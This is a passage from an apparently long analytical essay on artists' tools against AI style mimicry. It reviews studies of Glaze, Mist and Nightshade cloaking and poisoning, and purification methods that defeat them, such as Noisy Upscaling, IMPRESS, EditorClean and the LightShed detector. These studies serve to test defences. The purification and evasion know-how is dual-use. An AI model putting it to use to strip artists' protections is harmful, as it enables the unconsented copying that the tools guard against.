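Eyeo's defenders reasonably argue that websites need income, many users don't mind an unobtrusive advertisement, and anyone who does can change the setting. The German publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, and the country's highest civil court ruled for Eyeo in 2018. But the criteria dealt with how advertisements looked, so they didn't help readers who had installed the program to avoid tracking. Eyeo could now make money from its users' refusal to see advertisements by selling exceptions to it.

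Others kept refusing, including Raymond Hill, whose free blocker uBlock Origin takes no money and has no paid list. But Google changed the rules for add-ons in Chrome, and the full version stopped working there.

Three conditions made the toll gate possible: one company controlled the list, most users never changed the default, and the program could let a paying advertiser through at any moment. Glaze and Nightshade meet only the first, and only in part. The SAND Lab controls the programs but doesn't sell them, and once an artist has posted a cloaked picture, the lab can't remove the cloak for a company that pays. A company that wants the clean picture has to get it from whoever holds the original, which may be the artist, the client who commissioned it or the website where the artist uploaded it before cloaking, so if a toll gate for art appears, one of them will probably run it.

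### Signs of absorption

The cases suggest some things to look for in any later dispute, the artists' included:

- The people who run the means of refusal start to live on money from the companies that users are refusing, as Eyeo did.
- The default moves from "no, unless I agree" to "yes, unless I object".
- The firms that a rule binds gain a large say in writing it, as in organic food.
- The name stays the same while the requirement behind it weakens, as when the coffee price stood still.
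- Payment goes first to managers, platforms and owners of big catalogues, and the people who complained get what is left.

A single sign proves little. Firms sit on the boards that write standards in most industries, for example, and a standard they refused to follow would be useless. The payments and the default are the strongest signs, because they can be checked and they change what happens to people who do nothing.

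The list also has a weakness, because its four cases are famous as stories of absorption and signs drawn from them will naturally fit. To learn what leads to absorption, you would have to start from all the protests of some period and see how they ended.

Commerce doesn't absorb every tool of refusal. In 2003 the American government opened a register of telephone numbers that telemarketers may not call, and people added about 50 million numbers within months. Telemarketers pay to consult the register, as companies paid Eyeo, but they get only a list of numbers to avoid, and the fee doesn't buy the right to call them. Swindlers ignore the register, and it has hardly ended nuisance calls, but nobody sold companies exemptions from it.

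A theory of absorption can also be made so broad that no evidence would count against it, with companies accused of domination when they ignore their critics and of co-optation when they give way. Hebdige thought that styles of protest "must inevitably end" in new conventions and new goods, whatever their politics. Khayati quotes the maxim "Whatever doesn't kill power is killed by it", by which any protest short of revolution has failed. The claim is worth testing only if its proponents state in advance what would refute it. For artists, a fair test is whether trainers ask before they use a picture and whether the money reaches the people who made it. If both happened, it would be unreasonable to call the result absorption just because the trainers were still in business.

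### Absorption as partial victory

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson drew a broad sample of 53 American groups that had challenged an authority or employer between 1800 and 1945, including unions and religious and political movements. He scored each group on whether its opponent came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its people, and on whether those people gained any of the benefits they sought. Together, the two scores give four possible outcomes.

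| Outcome | Accepted as a voice? | New benefits? | Groups (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | 6 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

Co-optation was the rarest outcome among the groups Gamson studied. Nearly half won something, and groups were far more likely to get nothing at all than to be co-opted. Gamson counts a group as co-opted only if it won no real benefit, and his sample ends in 1945, before rock bands or browser add-ons existed. Still, people who warn artists against being bought off may be worrying about a less common danger than getting nothing.

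Gamson's questions also sort the four cases differently. Downloaders won cheap access to nearly all music, but the labels only ever regarded them as thieves, so this was pre-emption. The coffee cooperatives got recognition and a better price, which counts as a full response, although a yes-or-no score doesn't show that the price loses value each year. For an illustrator, the difference between a full response and pre-emption may not matter much. If a company paid for pictures without ever talking to an artists' association, the illustrator would still have the money, even if the association felt snubbed.

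### Resistance that matters without winning

James Scott, a political scientist, thought that scholars who looked only for organised movements missed most of what powerless people do. In the late 1970s he lived for nearly two years in a Malaysian rice village where landowners had begun hiring combine harvesters, which took away much of poor villagers' paid work. His resulting book, *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), is a study of foot-dragging, pilfering, false compliance, gossip and quiet sabotage.

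Some of the resistance failed. Groups of women tried to avoid planting rice for farmers who had used the machines, but gave up when the farmers threatened to hire outsiders. Resistance to the state's religious tithe on rice worked very well. Farmers under-reported their land, delivered wet or dirty grain, or didn't pay, until the authorities collected only a fraction of what was due. Nobody led this or announced it. Scott compared such acts to the tiny animals that together build a coral reef, on which a ship of state may run aground.

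Claire Tanner makes a similar case for data poisoning in an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff (2026). Tanner places it in a tradition with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up a seat, which led to a 13-month bus boycott in Alabama, and with hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. T.J. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, had earlier argued in the same outlet that poisoning is more than a technical nuisance. Thomson connects it with the make-up patterns that artists designed to confuse face recognition, and sees it as a response to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights" of artists and users.

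But Parks's protest was quite different from the salted sugar. Most philosophers start from John Rawls's 1971 definition of civil disobedience as a public breach of law that aims to change the law or a policy. Parks broke a segregation rule in front of everyone and let the police arrest her. An artist who follows the Nightshade guide leaves poisoned pictures unlabelled and probably breaks no law, which is much closer to salting the sugar. This difference affects what poisoning can achieve, because open lawbreaking confronts the public with a moral question, while sabotage works only through the damage it does or the fear of it.

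MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes proposals by Northwestern University researchers who treat that fear as bargaining power. Users can strike by deleting or withholding their data, or they can supply meaningless or harmful data. The browser add-on AdNauseam does the latter by clicking on every advertisement, which hides the user's real interests from Google. Unlike Adblock Plus, it doesn't let companies pay for exceptions. But Google could also shut it out more easily, and removed it from the Chrome store in 2017.

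Scott's villagers had one advantage over all of these, because they kept the grain they held back in their own barns, while an artist who posts a cloaked picture has handed over the whole picture.

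## Does a cloak survive a forger who adapts?

Since March 2023, forgers have had cloaked pictures to experiment on, and researchers have tested what a forger could do with them. The cloaks that artists first relied on did badly in these tests. Free software that already existed when Glaze came out could undo most of its effect. The research provides much less evidence about the version artists download today, because the later studies tested other programs.

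### The lab's own countermeasures

Shan and colleagues expected forgers to try to defeat the cloak. They assumed an opponent with the weights of a good base model, copies of the artist's pictures and a great deal of computing power, which describes a company better than a hobbyist. They asked 151 artists, all volunteers from the first survey, to judge imitations by a forger who had used countermeasures. The protection rating stayed above 85% against every countermeasure, compared with more than 92% when the forger used none.

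One countermeasure did the forger little good in the lab's test. It compressed each cloaked picture as a JPEG and then enlarged it with an upscaler, an AI model that turns a small picture into a large, sharp one. The approach was sensible because JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and a faint perturbation consists largely of such detail. The upscaler then redraws what the compression spoiled.

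The rating's bias towards Glaze matters more here than in the ordinary tests. Crude purification damages pictures, a model trained on damaged pictures draws badly, and raters could count the bad drawings as a success for Glaze. So the 85% figure mixes the effect of the cloak with the effect of crude purification, and a gentler method might lower it a lot.

### IMPRESS

In 2023, Bochuan Cao and colleagues published IMPRESS, the first purification program built specifically against style cloaks. If you run an ordinary picture through Stable Diffusion's encoder and then its decoder, you get nearly the same picture. A cloaked picture comes back changed, because the cloak has shifted the features the encoder reads towards another style, and the decoder draws from those features. IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks almost identical to the cloaked one but comes back nearly unchanged, on the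 theory that such a picture no longer carries the cloak. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, this recovered part of the style that Glaze had hidden.

The Chicago lab replied in December 2023 with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. According to Hönig and colleagues, its main objections were that Cao's team had scored the imitations with software instead of asking people, and that purification had little effect on work by artists who were not already famous.

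The second objection is more serious. Stable Diffusion learned Monet's style from its original training data, so after fine-tuning on half-cleaned Monets, it may still produce a decent Monet because of that earlier training. A test on famous painters therefore can't show whether the style came from the purified images or the base model.

### Ten artists, fifty judgements each

Hönig and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, designed a study that met both objections. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

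They chose five historical artists and five working artists from ArtStation whose pictures are unlikely to appear often in the training data. They protected 18 pictures by each artist separately with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, always at the strongest setting. The forger got only protected pictures, which is the best case for the artist. The lab keeps Glaze's code private and could not share it, so the team ran the released Windows program, version 1.1.1.

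They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a popular free script and used the resulting models to generate pictures of ten subjects in each artist's style, including a shoe and an astronaut riding a horse. They did this with the protected pictures unaltered and again after each of four kinds of purification.

A forger's simplest countermeasure is to add faint random noise to the pictures. The cloak depends on an exact pattern across many pixels, and the noise disturbs it.

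DiffPure, an older method, adds noise to the cloaked painting and then uses a second diffusion model to remove it. That model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Mist's developers reported that their tool withstood DiffPure, but they had tested it with an outdated, low-resolution diffusion model. A more recent model was much better at removing the perturbation.

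The third method, Noisy Upscaling, is a small change to the countermeasure that had failed in the Chicago lab's tests. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler magnified the blocky traces left by JPEG compression instead of removing them. Its developers had trained it on pictures with random noise added, however, so it removes noise well. The team replaced the compression with noise, and the upscaler then removed the noise and much of the cloak without leaving visible marks.

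The last method, an extended version of IMPRESS, needs access to the model's inner workings. The other three only change the pictures, so a forger could use them even with a commercial service that fine-tunes a hidden model on a customer's uploads.

#### What the score means

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair came from a model trained on protected art. The other came from a model trained on the same artist's clean art. Five workers judged every pair, in one study for which picture looked better and in another for which was closer to the artist's style, and the team averaged the two answers. An artist's score is the share of judgements that favoured the picture from protected art:

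$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\ \sum_{\text{raters}}\mathbb{1}[\text{protected-art picture preferred}]$$

The $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when a rater prefers the picture from protected art and 0 otherwise. Ten prompts and five raters give 50 judgements, so if 21 of them favour that picture, the score is 42%. A perfect cloak would keep the score near 0%. At 50%, the raters have no overall preference, so the forger has done as well as someone with the clean originals.

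#### What they found

Glaze did poorly even without purification. Raters preferred the imitation of Glazed art to the imitation of clean art in 30% of comparisons, but the lab's own results imply that this should happen at most about 10% of the time. In its tests, about 4% of the imitations of clean art failed and about 6% of the imitations of cloaked art succeeded. An imitation of cloaked art can win only if it succeeded or its rival failed.

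Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning script. They discussed it with the Chicago researchers, who shared the script from the original tests. The two scripts differed mainly in software library, model and settings. Nobody designed the free script to get around Glaze, so a forger could have defeated much of its protection by accident, and artists can't control which script a forger uses.

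Noisy Upscaling worked best, with a median score above 40% against each of the three tools. It did as well on the working artists (43.5%) as on the historical ones (42.2%), so the lab's second objection to IMPRESS does not apply to it. The extended IMPRESS, though more complex, gave no significant advantage over simply changing the pictures.

When the team took the best of the four results for each prompt, the forger did better than someone training once on clean art. This comparison favors the forger, who gets four tries against one and has human raters pick the best. But real forgers can also try several times and judge the results themselves.

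Some artists kept far more protection than others, which the median does not show. These were often artists whose style the model copied badly even from clean pictures. The team also looked at cases where all five raters preferred the picture from clean art. Many of the rejected pictures were clear and free of the cloak's distortions, and neither picture in the pair matched the artist's style well. In those cases the artist was protected because the model copied the style poorly, not because of the cloak.

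#### How far to trust it

The raters were not artists. Hönig and colleagues asked artists to take part, but most were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of tools they rely on. A few agreed that the methods had copied their styles. Non-artists are probably easier to fool, but they are the people who buy illustrations. In the Chicago lab's survey, several artists said they could tell an imitation from an original on close inspection but doubted that the public would notice.

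The study tested only ten artists and one base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. The team chose that model because all three tools were supposed to work against it, which makes the tools' failures stronger evidence against them. The study does not show how the same cloaks would do against a model with a different encoder, though there is little reason to expect them to do better against a model their makers never targeted.

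### Glaze 2.1

The lab released Glaze 2.0 after Hönig and colleagues in Zurich had finished their user study, and Mist's developers updated their tool too. The Zurich team tried the same methods on both new versions and found them no harder to beat. They told the developers of both tools before publishing, and the lab responded with Glaze 2.1. Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, mentions no further change to the cloak in the current version, 2.2, so artists who use Glaze today probably have the protection designed in 2024.

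Hönig and colleagues report no test of 2.1. They warn that future attacks could target it as theirs targeted its predecessors. A long record of similar failures supports the warning, but nobody can say how much protection 2.1 would lose until someone carries out such an attack.

### Purification with ordinary image generators

By 2026 a forger hardly needed a special method, because many image generators could edit a picture according to an instruction. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted such models to remove the noise from protected pictures. They tested four models with public weights and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, in eight case studies covering six protection schemes.

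The approach works for much the same reason as DiffPure. The models compress a picture into features that preserve what people notice, and they were trained on so many clean pictures that they redraw the scene without the odd texture. Newer and larger models generally removed the protection better. One of the schemes alters photographs of faces so that a deepfake program can't reconstruct the person. The program recovered the right identity in 63% of cases after purification with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in 78% after purification with Stable Diffusion 3. A forger can therefore get a better purifier by waiting for the next release.

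Only one of the six schemes, Mist, is a cloak against style mimicry. The others are three watermarks, the face protection and a mark that lets an owner trace misuse. To test Mist, the team fine-tuned a model on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings and used CLIP to classify the style of its output. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three guesses for 1.3% of the generated pictures without purification, 48.2% after purification with a purpose-built tool and 74.6% after purification with FLUX, an open model. These differences are large, but the test was small, covered only one of the world's most famous styles and was scored by software. The Chicago lab's complaints about IMPRESS apply to it in full.

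A second test of Mist used human judges, but with photographs of cats instead of art. In over 80% of pairs, raters found pictures generated from images GPT-4o had purified more fitting than pictures generated from the untouched originals. They also saw no significant difference in quality between pictures generated from the originals and pictures generated from unpurified Mist images. Either Mist had little effect in that setting or 15 participants were too few to detect it, so we learn little from the test about how well purification removes a working cloak.

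Pleimling and colleagues also tried to strengthen two of the schemes by putting their own purifier into the program that computes the perturbation, so that each change had to survive it. The face protection held on only about three of 17 pictures, and the tracing mark held on none. Neither scheme is a style cloak, but this is the obvious defence for Glaze to try, and it failed on both schemes tested.

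#### Why a different model strips a cloak

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains why purification is so easy. (This group, based mainly at Peking University, has no connection with Ben Zhao's lab.) A classifier only labels a picture, so an alteration that fails to fool one classifier is still there for the next. An image generator draws a new picture, and if the alteration fails to mislead the generator, the new picture won't contain it. So if a cloak doesn't carry over to a different generator, a forger can use that generator to make a clean copy, then use the copy with any other model.

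Their purifier, EditorClean, uses a generator with a different kind of denoiser from Stable Diffusion's. They trained it on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with random noise added, and no protected ones. It takes about a minute per picture on a high-end gaming card, compared with 12 minutes for IMPRESS.

They tested it on 2,100 editing tasks with six protections, including Mist and PhotoGuard, and measured how closely each edit matched the same edit of the clean original, in decibels, where higher means closer. For pictures protected with Mist, the match rose from 14.6 without purification to 17.9 after it. For DiffusionGuard, a newer tool, it rose from 15.2 to 19.3. Purified pictures still matched less closely than unprotected ones, which reached 22.2 even when compressed before the edit. But a forger needs only a usable picture, not an exact match.

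The same tests support some of the Chicago lab's doubts about IMPRESS. For five of the six protections, edits made after IMPRESS matched the clean edits less closely than edits made without purification.

Zhao and colleagues edited portraits, objects and animals, so their results show that a different model removes perturbations, but not that a forger can then learn a style from the purified pictures. The Zurich study remains the best evidence on style. The two studies are consistent, since Noisy Upscaling also passes the picture through a model that the cloak was not computed for.

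### Some pictures hold better than others

An average protection rate is of limited use to an illustrator who wants to know whether a particular picture is protected, and a single picture can be enough to copy a style. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, published in November, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 300 artworks with six protection methods at nine strengths each. They trained a separate model on each protected artwork so that the perturbations on other pictures could not affect the result.

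Their score measures how much of the imitation a perturbation prevents:

$$s=\frac{S_o-S_p}{S_o-S_b}$$

$S_o$ is how closely the output resembles the artwork's style after training on the original, $S_p$ is the resemblance after training on the protected version, and $S_b$ is the base model's resemblance before either training. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6, so the perturbation prevented 60% of what the forger would have gained. A score of 0 means no protection. Scores below 0 are set to 0, and scores above 1 are set to 1. The team used two measures of style and a similar score for picture quality. Five raters chose the score at which about half of the forger's pictures no longer showed the style or were too distorted to use, and the team counted an artwork as protected if it reached that score.

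The same method at the same strength protected some artworks well and others hardly at all. The differences between artworks were 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as the differences between repeated training runs on one artwork. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others.

Far fewer artworks stayed protected after purification. The table gives the share that stayed protected when the team applied the same method at the same strength to every artwork.

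| What the forger did first | Style, first measure | Style, second measure | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| JPEG compression | 79% | 67% | 63% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 54% | 47% | 55% |

The rows are not quite comparable because the team allowed more visible perturbations in the second row than in the first, and used the strongest in the third. This favours the cloaks, but about half of the artworks still lost their protection. This test covered 100 artworks and three of the six methods, and Glaze was not among the six.

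If roughly half of the forger's pictures fail, the forger may only need to generate a few more. The strongest setting is also far more visible than most artists would accept. At about half that strength, the perturbations already scored between 0.16 and 0.23 on LPIPS, and only a third of artists in the Chicago lab's survey were willing to post a picture at 0.2.

Kang and colleagues therefore focused on choosing a suitable method and strength for each picture. Their program, PATINA, makes one quick trial perturbation, takes measurements and predicts the results of all 54 combinations, using about a quarter of the computation needed to train one imitation. With no purification, it cut the share of unprotected artworks from 18% to 4% on the first style measure, with perturbations no more visible on average. Against Noisy Upscaling, it could do little except warn the artist. It flagged 48% of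 the artworks as ones no combination would protect, and only a third of those held up, compared with 74% of the others. An artist could use that warning to decide which pictures to post at a small size or not at all.

#### Flat colours and busy textures

Cloaks may protect illustrators with a flat, cartoon-like style less well. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* says that flat-shaded art is easier to purify than heavily textured art, but it makes this claim in a survey of earlier work, without data or a reference. The claim is plausible, since a purifier can separate a faint texture from an even background more easily than from brushstrokes.

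In newer measurements made without purification, Kang and colleagues found that textured art was harder to protect. They ranked the artworks by how much data JPEG needs to store their detail, and the average protection score fell by 0.10 to 0.20 between the plainest quarter and the busiest. But the hardest of their three collections to protect was the one with the most flat designs and modern digital art, and texture did not explain why.

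Both claims could be true, since cloaks may take hold more easily on plain pictures and also come off more easily. Kang and colleagues found that JPEG compression removes weak perturbations first, and that the easy pictures lose the most protection because PATINA gives them the weakest perturbations. None of these studies compared flat and textured art before and after strong purification, which would settle the matter. Flat art has one definite disadvantage, because a perturbation of the same strength is more visible on it.

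Kang and colleagues also disagree with Hönig's Zurich team about why protection varies. The Zurich team thought artists often seemed well protected because the model copied them badly even without a cloak. In Kang's newer study, the artworks that models copied worst were never the easiest to protect. Its score corrects for poor copying, so it is the better guide to the cloak's own effect.

### Copying from one picture, with no training

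Everything so far assumes that the forger trains a model. Glaze depends on that training, because it works by teaching the model to connect the artist's name with the wrong style. But a chatbot with a modern image generator needs no further training to imitate an artist. A user can upload one painting and ask for a new scene in the same style.

Such a generator cuts the uploaded picture, called the reference, into patches and keeps their features available while it makes the new picture, called the canvas. At every step, each canvas patch takes information from the reference patches through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each patch contributes.

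This makes imitation easier, because the forger no longer needs 20 pictures, a graphics card or the patience to train a model. Cloaking only some pictures also protects artists much less. A few cloaked pictures can disrupt a forger's training, but a forger who needs only one picture can choose one without a cloak, and nearly every artist who was online before 2023 has uncloaked pictures.

A perturbation can still have an effect, since the generator has to encode the uploaded picture. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) recomputed PhotoGuard's attack for the encoder of FLUX.2, a recent open generator. The attack cut the share of successful edits from 81% to about 12%, but the perturbation was clearly visible. No one in these studies checked whether an existing Glaze cloak, computed for older encoders, affects FLUX.2. Kang and colleagues note that newer editors often get past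 protections designed for earlier models.

VETO itself, which came out in July 2026, attacks the attention. It searches for a perturbation that spreads the weights as evenly as possible, which means maximising their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j}A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$. VETO adds up the entropy from the canvas to the reference and from the reference to the canvas. If a canvas patch puts all its weight on one reference patch, its entropy is 0, and it can copy that patch in detail. If it spreads the weight evenly over 1,000 patches, its entropy is about 6.9, and it receives a blurred average of the whole picture. The artist doesn't need to know what the forger will ask for, because the search uses an empty instruction.

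VETO cut the share of successful edits from 81% to 3% on 300 editing tasks with FLUX.2. Its perturbation scored 0.054 on LPIPS, about the same as Glaze's perturbation in the main Glaze tests. The cloak also worked, without being recomputed, on four variants of FLUX.2, including a smaller model and one that other people had fine-tuned on a painter's style. Trying the same edit five times raised the success rate only to 7%. On FIBO-Edit, an editor from another company, VETO needed a stronger perturbation and still let about 10% of edits through. A single cloak could protect against both editors if the artist accepted a more visible change.

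Then the team altered the cloaked pictures in ordinary ways before editing them. The table gives the success rate for cloaked pictures as a percentage of the rate for uncloaked ones after the same treatment, so 100% means the cloak made no difference. For the last two columns, the team made the cloak stronger and computed it over randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies so that it would better withstand such changes.

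| Treatment before the edit | Faint cloak | Hardier cloak | Strongest hardier cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Cropping | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resizing | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| JPEG compression, then resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| GridPure, a diffusion purifier | 98% | 94% | 53% |
| Visibility (LPIPS) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The team compressed and then resized the images to simulate what social-media sites do to uploads. This wiped out the faint cloak completely, so a picture might lose its protection before any forger saw it. The strongest cloak survived all the ordinary treatments, but it was twice as visible as the level that two thirds of artists had refused. A purifier that the team had not prepared for still restored about half of the forger's success against it.

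Grebe and colleagues did not test style mimicry. They tested edits that change a scene or move a person or object into a new one, and counted an edit as failed if the subject lost its identity. Style mimicry may be harder to block, because the forger wants the colours and brushwork that run through the whole picture, and a blurred average might keep some of that. But style may instead depend on the fine detail that VETO scrambles, and an experiment to find out would be easy to run.

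VETO is also hard to use against commercial chatbots because it needs the generator's weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private. An artist can compute a cloak on an open model and hope it works on the chatbot's model, but the evidence from EditorClean suggests that the cloak will often fail on a model with a different design. Computing a cloak took about 70 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card and used 34 gigabytes of its memory, far more than an illustrator's laptop has.

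### What would settle it

Repeating the Zurich study on the current version of Glaze would do much to settle the argument about it. The program is a free download, and Hönig and colleagues have already shown that you can test it without the source code. The forger should have the best purifiers of 2026 and be free to design a new one to defeat Glaze 2.1, because a test using only methods the lab has already patched against would prove little. If raters still preferred the picture from clean art nine times out of ten, the lab could fairly claim that it had fixed the problem, at least for now. If they again chose the picture from cloaked art more than 40% of the time, it would be hard to go on treating each new version as a repair.

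Such a study should use working artists whose styles base models can't imitate when prompted with their names. It should include equal amounts of flat and textured work. Both artists and ordinary buyers should judge the results, since the two groups may disagree and each matters for a different kind of harm. The study should score the best picture a forger gets from a reasonable number of tries, because that is the one a forger would publish.

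As a separate test, researchers should upload one cloaked painting to several current chatbots, ask for something new in the same style, and compare the results with those from the clean painting. If the cloak makes no difference, better tests of fine-tuning will matter less every year, because fewer forgers will fine-tune.

Someone also needs to keep a fixed set of pictures, cloaked once, and test them each year against the generators and purifiers available then, to measure how fast the protection decays. The tools' makers and critics agree that it decays, but an artist deciding what to post needs to know whether that takes six months or ten years.

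## Can poisoned images damage a large model in practice?

In the SAND Lab's tests, a few hundred poisoned images were enough to spoil a model's images of a concept. Commercial trainers prepare millions of pictures automatically, discarding poor ones, rewriting captions and mixing in clean data whether or not anyone has tried to poison the set. Whether a commercial model would be damaged depends on how many poisoned images get through this process and how much clean data there is to outweigh them.

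### Filters and new captions

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade against several defences that a trainer could easily set up. They made 300 poisoned images for each concept and tried them on the model they had trained from scratch and on Stable Diffusion XL.

One defence is to discard the images on which a clean model makes the largest errors, because poisoned images conflict with what the model has learned. This filter caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Because 159 poisoned images still got through, the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%. A stricter filter would discard more useful training data, because many ordinary web pictures also produce large errors, and the odd ones often teach a model about unusual cases.

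A trainer could also watch for a sudden rise in pictures of one subject, but Shan and colleagues object that news and fashion cause such rises all the time. If poison amounts to 2% of the clean pictures of a concept, as their estimate suggests, the rise would also be very small.

Recaptioning is the defence most like current practice. The trainer discards the captions scraped with the images and uses software to write new ones. This corrects false alt text, but Nightshade's captions are already accurate. When the team recaptioned every image with BLIP, a captioning model, it still described most poisoned images of dogs as dogs, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%.

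These are good results for Nightshade, but nobody had built any of the filters to recognise it specifically. The record of earlier defences suggests that the important test is whether Nightshade can evade a filter designed to detect it.

### Clean training afterwards

Trainers keep updating their models, but poison can survive later training on clean pictures. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion XL and then trained it on another 200,000 clean pictures drawn at random from LAION-5B, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

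This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 200,000 pictures covered all kinds of subjects, so the poisoned concept got very little remedial training. If dogs are as common in that set as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 200 of the captions mentioned a dog, and for most nouns the figure would be below 80. A trainer who noticed that a model drew bad dogs could collect 20,000 good photographs of dogs and train on those, which would be a much harder test of the poison. A modest amount of clean data was enough to overcome error-minimising noise, which protects pictures against classifiers.

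### Poison computed on the wrong model

An artist computes the poison on a public model, but the trainer may be building a different one. In the 2023 tests of four models, poison made on one and used on another still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

Two years later, the same lab was less optimistic. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, including Shan, Zheng and Zhao, wrote that attacks like Nightshade need knowledge of the feature space of the model in training, and that poison computed for one model is likely to have little effect on others. They offer this as background and don't measure it, so the 2023 figures remain the only direct test. Still, the later view fits better with the finding that generators of a different design could strip out cloaks. The 2023 results may be compatible with it if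 the four models tested then had more in common with one another than with the models companies train now, many of which have encoders that artists have never seen.

### LightShed

Anyone who downloads Nightshade can make as many matching clean and poisoned images as they like. For *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran the protection programs on their own pictures and trained a network on both versions until it could estimate the perturbation from the poisoned version alone.

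A detector can learn to recognize the changes because one program makes them all. Hanna Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the poison looks different in each image but is "still the same process". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* finds that Glaze and Nightshade concentrate their changes along the directions that already dominate the picture, rather than scattering them like random noise. This makes the changes harder for a person to see and gives a detector something regular to look for.

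For each new picture $x$, LightShed works as follows:

1. **Estimate the perturbation.** The first half of the network suppresses the picture's content. The second half draws what is left, which is the estimate $\hat\delta$.
2. **Decide whether the picture is poisoned.** The program measures the entropy of the estimate, $H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of the estimate that has the value $k$. For a clean picture the estimate should be almost blank. If every pixel has the same value, $H$ is 0. A real perturbation leaves a varied pattern and a higher $H$, and the program flags any picture above a set threshold.
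3. **Remove the perturbation.** The program subtracts the estimate: $x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$.

LightShed caught 99.98% of the Nightshade images in the test and flagged no clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that it works against Glaze and several other tools, and that a single trained network can recognise more than one of them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* reports that LightShed still works on images that have two protections or have been moderately processed. In that paper's own experiments, applying one protection after another made the traces easier to detect. Artists who follow the lab's advice and run Glaze after Nightshade may therefore make their protection easier to detect.

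A filter with a 99.98% catch rate misses two of every 10,000 poisoned images. By the 2% estimate, spoiling "dragon" in a model trained on LAION-Aesthetic would take about 12,500 poisoned images. If artists posted that many, two or three would reach the model, and they would have to post more than 60 million to get 12,500 past the filter. The real catch rate on scraped pictures is probably lower, since websites resize and compress uploads and the lab can change its program. But even a filter that caught only 90% would raise the number artists need to post from 12,500 to 125,000.

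Mistakenly discarding some clean images would also do a trainer little harm. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering unsafe images out of an image generator's training data caused no systematic loss of quality. That was a safety filter, and unsafe images made up only 1.2% of the unfiltered data, but nobody has suggested that poisoned art makes up close to 1% of the web.

The researchers present LightShed as a warning to artists and a reason to build better tools. The LightShed project page offers the code only on request, for research. This may stop a hobbyist, but a company with machine-learning staff could build its own version from the published method. If the Chicago lab changes Nightshade to escape the detector, a model trainer can run the new version and retrain the detector on it. Pictures already online would keep the old fingerprint.

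### Dropping a picture or cleaning it

The effect of detection on the artist depends on what the trainer does next. If the trainer discards the flagged picture, the model doesn't learn from it, which Shan counts as a win. The poison then no longer deters scraping, but it works as a "do not train" mark. It has one advantage over robots.txt, because it is in the pixels and stays with the picture wherever it goes.

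If a trainer subtracts the perturbation and trains on the cleaned picture, the artist has neither kept the work out of training nor damaged the model. The University of Cambridge describes LightShed as making protected pictures usable for training again. The subtraction takes little extra work because the program has already estimated the perturbation.

Older purifiers made cleaning a large dataset look impractical. Wu and colleagues ran DiffPure on 50,000 pictures, which took more than 26 days on one Titan RTX card, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, 100 million pictures would take some 140 years on one card, or about 52 days on a thousand cards. DiffPure also damaged the pictures so much that captions written from them often fell below the quality that trainers usually accept, and more than a quarter of the dataset would have been discarded. However, Wu and colleagues used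 the original 2022 setup, and the Zurich team that tested Glaze had already found that a newer diffusion model cleans pictures much better.

I expect a company building a base model to make this choice mostly for convenience, because a few thousand missing pictures make no difference to a dataset of billions.

A company that wants a rare subject or a particular look has more reason to clean poisoned images. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

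### Poisoning the captions instead

Wu and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of 13 image generators released between late 2022 and late 2024 to see how trainers prepare their data. Three of them, including FLUX, disclosed nothing useful. Of the other ten, nine acknowledged using pictures from the internet. Every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3, in 2023, used captions written by a vision-language model, a chatbot-like model that can describe pictures. Scraped pictures with machine-written captions were the norm, though some trainers avoid the open web. Adobe, for example, says it trained its Firefly generator on licensed and public-domain pictures.

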